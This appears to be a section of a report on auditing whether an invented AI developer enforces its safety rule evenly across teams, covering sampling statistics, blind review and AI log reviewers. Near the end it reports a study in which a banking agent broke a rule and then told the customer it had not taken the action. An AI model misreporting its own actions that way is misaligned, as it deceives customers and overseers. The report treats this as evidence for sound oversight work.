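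Rotating auditors between teams can keep them from growing too close to any one team. This is not enough if the audited party picks the next auditor. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, a factory could replace one lenient firm with another. Moving staff from product teams into audit and back is a different practice, and the evidence on audit units used as training grounds counts against it. If an AI developer needs engineers' knowledge, it could borrow them as advisers and leave the ratings to career auditors. It could also make anyone who leaves the audit unit wait two years before joining a team they have audited.

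Rechecking is the part of the Gujarat reform that AI developers could copy most closely. Auditors there knew that engineers would recheck one in five of their readings, but not which ones. The engineers were not allowed to audit those factories themselves, so they could not win business by making the auditors look bad. A developer could have an outside assessor rerun a random fifth of the evaluations that its audit unit has passed. The assessor would have an advantage over the engineers, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can save an exact copy of the model for retesting.

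Many of an auditor's conclusions depend on judgement and cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. A second auditor could check them by rating the same files without seeing the original ratings. Some disagreement would be normal, but if the new ratings were consistently harsher for one product and matched the old ones for the rest, the board should find out why the original auditor was more lenient with that product.

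## Testing whether a safety policy is applied evenly: a worked example

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, has 12 product teams and one safety rule: no model ships before a required evaluation is complete. Each team launches two models a year, so the company makes 24 launches a year. Its auditors can read the release records but cannot stop a launch. They want to know whether anyone breaks the rule and whether Larkfield enforces it more strictly on some teams than on others, and the second question is much harder to answer.

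### How many cases it takes to find a breach

Suppose a proportion p of all cases are breaches, and an auditor checks n cases picked at random. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one case in ten is a breach, 29 cases will all be clean only 4.7% of the time, so an auditor who checks 29 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If breaches are rarer, the auditor must check many more cases to have the same chance.

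| Share of cases that are breaches | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Official guidance uses similar numbers. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US body that regulates the auditors of listed companies, gives an example in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true deviation rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, calculates a sample of 32 items for a 10% rate and rounds it up to 35.

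The housing department's guide also suggests minimum samples for short lists, such as five items from a list of 20 to 49. That would be too few for Larkfield, because if two of its 24 launches broke the rule, a random sample of five would miss both 62% of the time. The auditors should check all 24, which would establish what happened that year if the records are complete and accurate. It would be weaker evidence of Larkfield's habits, because a company that breaks the rule in 12% of launches would still have a year with no violations about once in 20.

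### Comparing two teams

Suppose one team finishes its evaluation before 95% of launches and another before only 80%. By the usual convention, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when two teams are really the same, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of cases needed from each team is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the two teams' results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take much more data to detect. The formula gives about 72, and a slightly more exact version gives about 75. At two launches a year, Larkfield's auditors would need more than 37 years of records.

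The National Health Service in England met the same problem when it began publishing mortality rates for individual surgeons in 2013. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how often those figures would reveal a dangerous surgeon. The typical colon cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. A surgeon with triple that death rate would have had only about a 20% chance of standing out. Across six types of operation, all but one surgeon had published figures that were rated acceptable, which did not surprise the researchers. A board should be no more reassured by hearing that no Larkfield team stands out than by those ratings.

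Real launches are also hard to compare because they differ so much. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent safety documents, on subjects ranging from an image classifier to a cyber model.

Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring more frequent events, which at Larkfield could be requests for exceptions or for access to restricted models. If each team makes 150 access requests a year, six months of records would be enough to compare any two teams.

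These smaller events are only a stand-in for launches. An executive may handle access requests carefully and still bend the rules once a year for the flagship model. The formula also holds only if each case is a separate decision. If a manager approves 75 requests with one click, that is closer to one decision than to 75. Auditors should use the smaller events to decide where to look, but still read every launch file in full.

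### False alarms among 12 teams

Twelve teams make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). If the auditors test every pair and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect about three false alarms even if Larkfield treats every team identically. An audit unit without line authority relies on its credibility, and it could lose a good deal of it by reporting those three as favouritism.

The auditors could divide the 5% by 66 and demand much stronger evidence for each pair, but they would need about 170 cases from each team instead of 75. A less demanding approach is to compare each team with the other 11 combined, which takes 12 tests and produces 0.6 false alarms on average. They could also start with a single test of whether the 12 teams differ at all, and stop if it detects no difference.

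A team that fails a test may have done nothing unusual. Suppose Larkfield favours exactly one team, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting favouritism. On average the auditors will flag 0.8 favoured teams and 0.55 ordinary ones (11 teams × 5%), so about four in ten flagged teams will be ordinary. If the chance of detection is only 20%, as with the surgeons, the share rises to nearly three in four.

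Even very large samples leave doubt about individual cases. One experiment sent up to 1,000 invented job applications to each of 108 large US companies to test whether applicants with distinctively Black names heard back less often. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used the results to grade 97 of the companies, but they could use only four grades if they were to keep the share of wrongly ordered pairs to about 5%. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) uses the same experiment to examine which companies a regulator should audit. A standard method selected 35, but only 17 of them clearly belonged on the list.

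Larkfield's auditors will have far less data, so they should not rank the teams from first to twelfth. They could instead sort the teams into those that need a closer look and those that don't, and report the statistics only alongside what they find in the files.

### Equal totals can hide a difference

The auditors next compare two teams on 100 smaller decisions each, such as updates that needed a short evaluation before release. Both teams complied 88% of the time.

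| | Low-risk cases | High-risk cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Team B | 20 of 20 (100%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |

Team A complied less often than Team B in both risk groups. Its overall rate looks as good as Team B's only because most of its cases were low-risk, where both teams usually complied. If each team had handled equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk cases at these rates, Team A would have complied 77.5% of the time and Team B 92.5%. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox.

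A gap as large as the one in high-risk cases would arise by chance about two or three times in 100, but the low-risk gap could easily be luck, so the auditors should limit their finding to high-risk work. As with the university laboratories, a higher rate of breaches does not prove uneven enforcement. To test for that, the auditors would have to compare how managers responded to Team A's eight high-risk breaches and Team B's 12.

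Comparing teams within risk groups requires somebody to grade every case before anyone decides it. It also leaves fewer cases in each comparison, and Team A has only 20 high-risk ones. The main weakness is that the result depends on the grades. If Team A grades its own cases, it can make its record look better by grading some of the breaches as low-risk.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) deals with a similar problem in data on police stops in New York. It split the stops into two periods and used only the earlier one, from 2008 and 2009, to estimate how likely a stop was to turn up a weapon. Larkfield could likewise have someone outside the product teams set the grading rules from last year's cases and apply them to this year's. The grades should leave out commercial importance, because comparing the flagship only with other products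 that earn as much would hide any favouritism based on revenue.

According to the New York study, an outcome test, which compares how often each team's exceptions led to harm, can mislead. Suppose an executive grants exceptions with up to a 10% chance of harm for Team A, but only up to 5% for Team B. If nearly all of Team A's requests carry a 1% risk and most of Team B's carry 4%, Team A's exceptions will cause harm less often, even though the executive gives Team A more leeway.

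### Breaches that nobody recorded

So far the auditors have trusted Larkfield's records. Suppose Team C commits 20 breaches and logs a quarter of them, while Team D commits five and logs them all. Each team's log shows five breaches.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered nearly half of the missed events to be harm. Larkfield's teams might similarly leave out a late evaluation because they see it as a scheduling problem.

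Records can also mislead when the unfairness occurs before anyone writes anything down. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) examines police files that cover only encounters in which officers detained someone. If officers detain people from minorities on weaker grounds, the files will contain many minor encounters with them, and comparing how often officers used force across groups can severely understate the risk minorities face.

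The same thing could happen with exceptions at Larkfield. Suppose an executive informally tells a small team not to submit weak requests. The team submits ten strong ones and gets eight approved. The flagship team submits 40, some strong and some weak, and gets 32 approved. Both teams have an approval rate of 80%, although only the flagship team gets weak requests approved.

Taking a larger sample from the log would not help, because auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. The PCAOB warns of this problem and suggests starting from another source, such as shipping documents when a company may have left out sales. Larkfield's auditors could start from the servers' list of models that users have reached and check that each one matches a finished evaluation or an approved exception. To keep teams from improving their record by losing files, the auditors should ordinarily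 count a case as a breach if its file is missing and they cannot check it another way. The PCAOB standard advises this for tests of controls.

A second source also lets auditors estimate how many breaches are missing from the log. Suppose they find eight of Team C's breaches in the server data, and only two of them are in the team's log. Team C then appears to log about a quarter of its breaches, so its five logged breaches suggest a true total of about 20. Eight cases give only a rough estimate, and it will be too low if the team is more likely to log the breaches that are easy to find on the servers.

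The longer-term remedy is an exception register that lists every request to depart from the rule, including those that executives refused or teams withdrew. Each entry should give the date, team, risk grade, reason, requester, decision-maker and expiry date. Larkfield can make the register hard to avoid by having the release system reject any launch without the number of a finished evaluation or an approved exception. If the company handles 600 requests a year and each entry takes ten minutes, the register will take 100 hours of staff time a year, plus the time needed to build it.

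Even a well-kept register cannot include requests that nobody made, so the auditors could also ask each team once a year which requests it considered and dropped. The answers would be incomplete, but if the small teams dropped 30 and the flagship team dropped none, the auditors would know where to ask more questions.

### Deciding old requests again without names

The register shows who got exceptions, but not whether they deserved them. A blind second review tests this by having a qualified person decide a sample of old requests again without knowing which team made them, who sponsored them or what the first decision was.

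Suppose the reviewer reads 40 exceptions that executives granted to the flagship team and 40 they granted to other teams, and would have refused 12 of the flagship team's and 3 of the others'. The reviewer's strictness cannot explain the gap, because it would affect both sets, and chance would seldom produce a difference this large. The auditors would have good reason to ask the executives about those 12 decisions.

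The review could also include refused requests, so that the auditors can see how often the reviewer and the executives agree. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because two people who each approve 90% of requests at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

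A specialist spending two hours on each file would need four weeks to review 80 files. Hiding the team's identity is also difficult in a company with only 12 teams, because anyone who works there may recognise a model from its description. An outside reviewer would recognise fewer models but would need access to sensitive files.

Removing too much information can also mislead a reviewer. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle bank customers' requests, used a blind human check on labels that AI models had assigned. The checker's first form left out an identity check that the bank's system had already run, and the researchers later had to correct nine of the human labels. Similarly, a reviewer at Larkfield who could not see that a model was for 40 monitored employees might wrongly conclude that the exception was reckless.

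### Identical requests under different sponsors

Real requests always differ in some way, so an executive can usually find a reason for treating two of them differently. Auditors can remove this excuse by writing one request and submitting copies under different sponsors.

Economists test employers in this way with invented job applications. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how much a single result can prove. Suppose an employer receives four applications, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names, and calls back only the two white applicants. There are six ways to choose two applications out of four, so an employer who ignored race would make this choice one time in six. In one earlier experiment, at most 56% of the employers who called back two applicants were not discriminating, and 34% of those who called back two chose only the white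 ones. The chance that such an employer was not discriminating is therefore at most:

(1/6 × 0.56) ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.27

This is grounds for suspicion, but punishing anyone who has a 27% chance of being innocent would be unfair. Sending more applications reduces the risk of false accusations. Kline and Walters estimate that with ten applications per job, a careful rule could identify 7% to 10% of discriminating employers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the rest. Accusing every employer whose result was significant at the 1% level would catch more, but most of the accusations would be wrong.

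If Larkfield's executives were like those employers, sending each executive ten test requests would fail to identify at least nine out of ten of those who favoured powerful sponsors. The auditors would do better to pool the results and test whether a powerful sponsor's name helps at Larkfield in general. That would be worth knowing if influential people there can ignore findings, as some senior scientists did in university laboratories.

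Employers expect applications from strangers, but Larkfield's executives know all 12 teams and would soon ask about a model they had never heard of. The auditors would also be deceiving colleagues whose cooperation they need. If an executive approved a test request, someone would have to cancel the approval before it took effect. Secret tests are therefore best kept for routine matters, such as access to a restricted dataset, and the board should agree to them in advance.

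An open version of the test needs fewer resources and no deception. The auditors give a group of managers the same written case, with a randomly chosen sponsor's name on each copy, and ask each manager for a decision. This would take each manager perhaps half an hour. But managers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than they would when making a real decision on the evening before a launch.

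### Using AI models to read the logs

Larkfield's systems produce far more logs than its auditors can read, so the auditors may want an AI model to search them for breaches. Several studies from 2026 tested this on the records of AI agents. The results apply only partly to staff decisions, but they show several ways such a reviewer can go wrong.

An AI reviewer can flag far too much. In *PROBE* (2026), one checked 207 cases in which human reviewers had found 42 violations. It caught 38 of them, but it also flagged 121 cases that the humans considered clean. For one of the policies classed as critical, every flag was false. An auditor who read only the flagged cases would still have had to read 159 of the 207.

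Other reviewers miss most breaches. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) evaluated a checker that had access only to the content of what agents wrote and did. It found only 40% of violations, though 96% of those it reported were real. Often it lacked the deciding fact, such as that a file was restricted to the personnel department. An AI reviewer at Larkfield would similarly need each model's risk grade and evaluation status, which may be stored in other systems.

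Combining several models does not necessarily help. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three AI models agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 runs in one set of tests, but it found only one of the five violations the humans had found, and Cohen's kappa was a low 0.14.

The logs may also be misleading. *The Harness Is the Model* found that in 26% of 287 episodes in which a banking agent broke a rule, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it carried out a withdrawal after the deadline and then wrote that the withdrawal period had expired. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Larkfield should therefore give its AI reviewer the system's record of actions as well as the messages.

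Summaries save reading time but can introduce errors. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) condensed agents' records into reusable ledgers and checked those against each policy. One policy prohibited agents from turning on a customer's roaming service. In 14 cases, the customer had turned it on, but a ledger written as a narrative mentioned only that it had been turned on. The AI reviewer wrongly flagged 12 of these cases. It flagged none of the other 247 cases without a violation.

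Errors of this kind could make an even-handed company look biased. Suppose two teams each have 100 log entries, of which 20 are breaches. With error rates like those in *PROBE*, the AI reviewer would flag about 77 of the first team's entries. If the second team wrote clearer logs, which halved the rate of false flags, the reviewer would flag about 47 of its entries. The auditors might conclude that the second team was much more careful, although both teams had broken the rule equally often.

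Gomez and colleagues point out that running such a system continuously also requires engineers to maintain it, digital skills that audit teams often lack, and secure handling of large amounts of sensitive data. They also cite the worry that automated audit tools need auditing themselves, which could lead to an endless chain of audits.

Human spot checks are a practical final step. For each team, an auditor could read a random sample of the flagged entries to see how many are false alarms, and a random 29 of the entries that the AI model passed. If a tenth of the team's passed entries contained breaches, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. For 12 teams, the auditor would read 348 passed entries.
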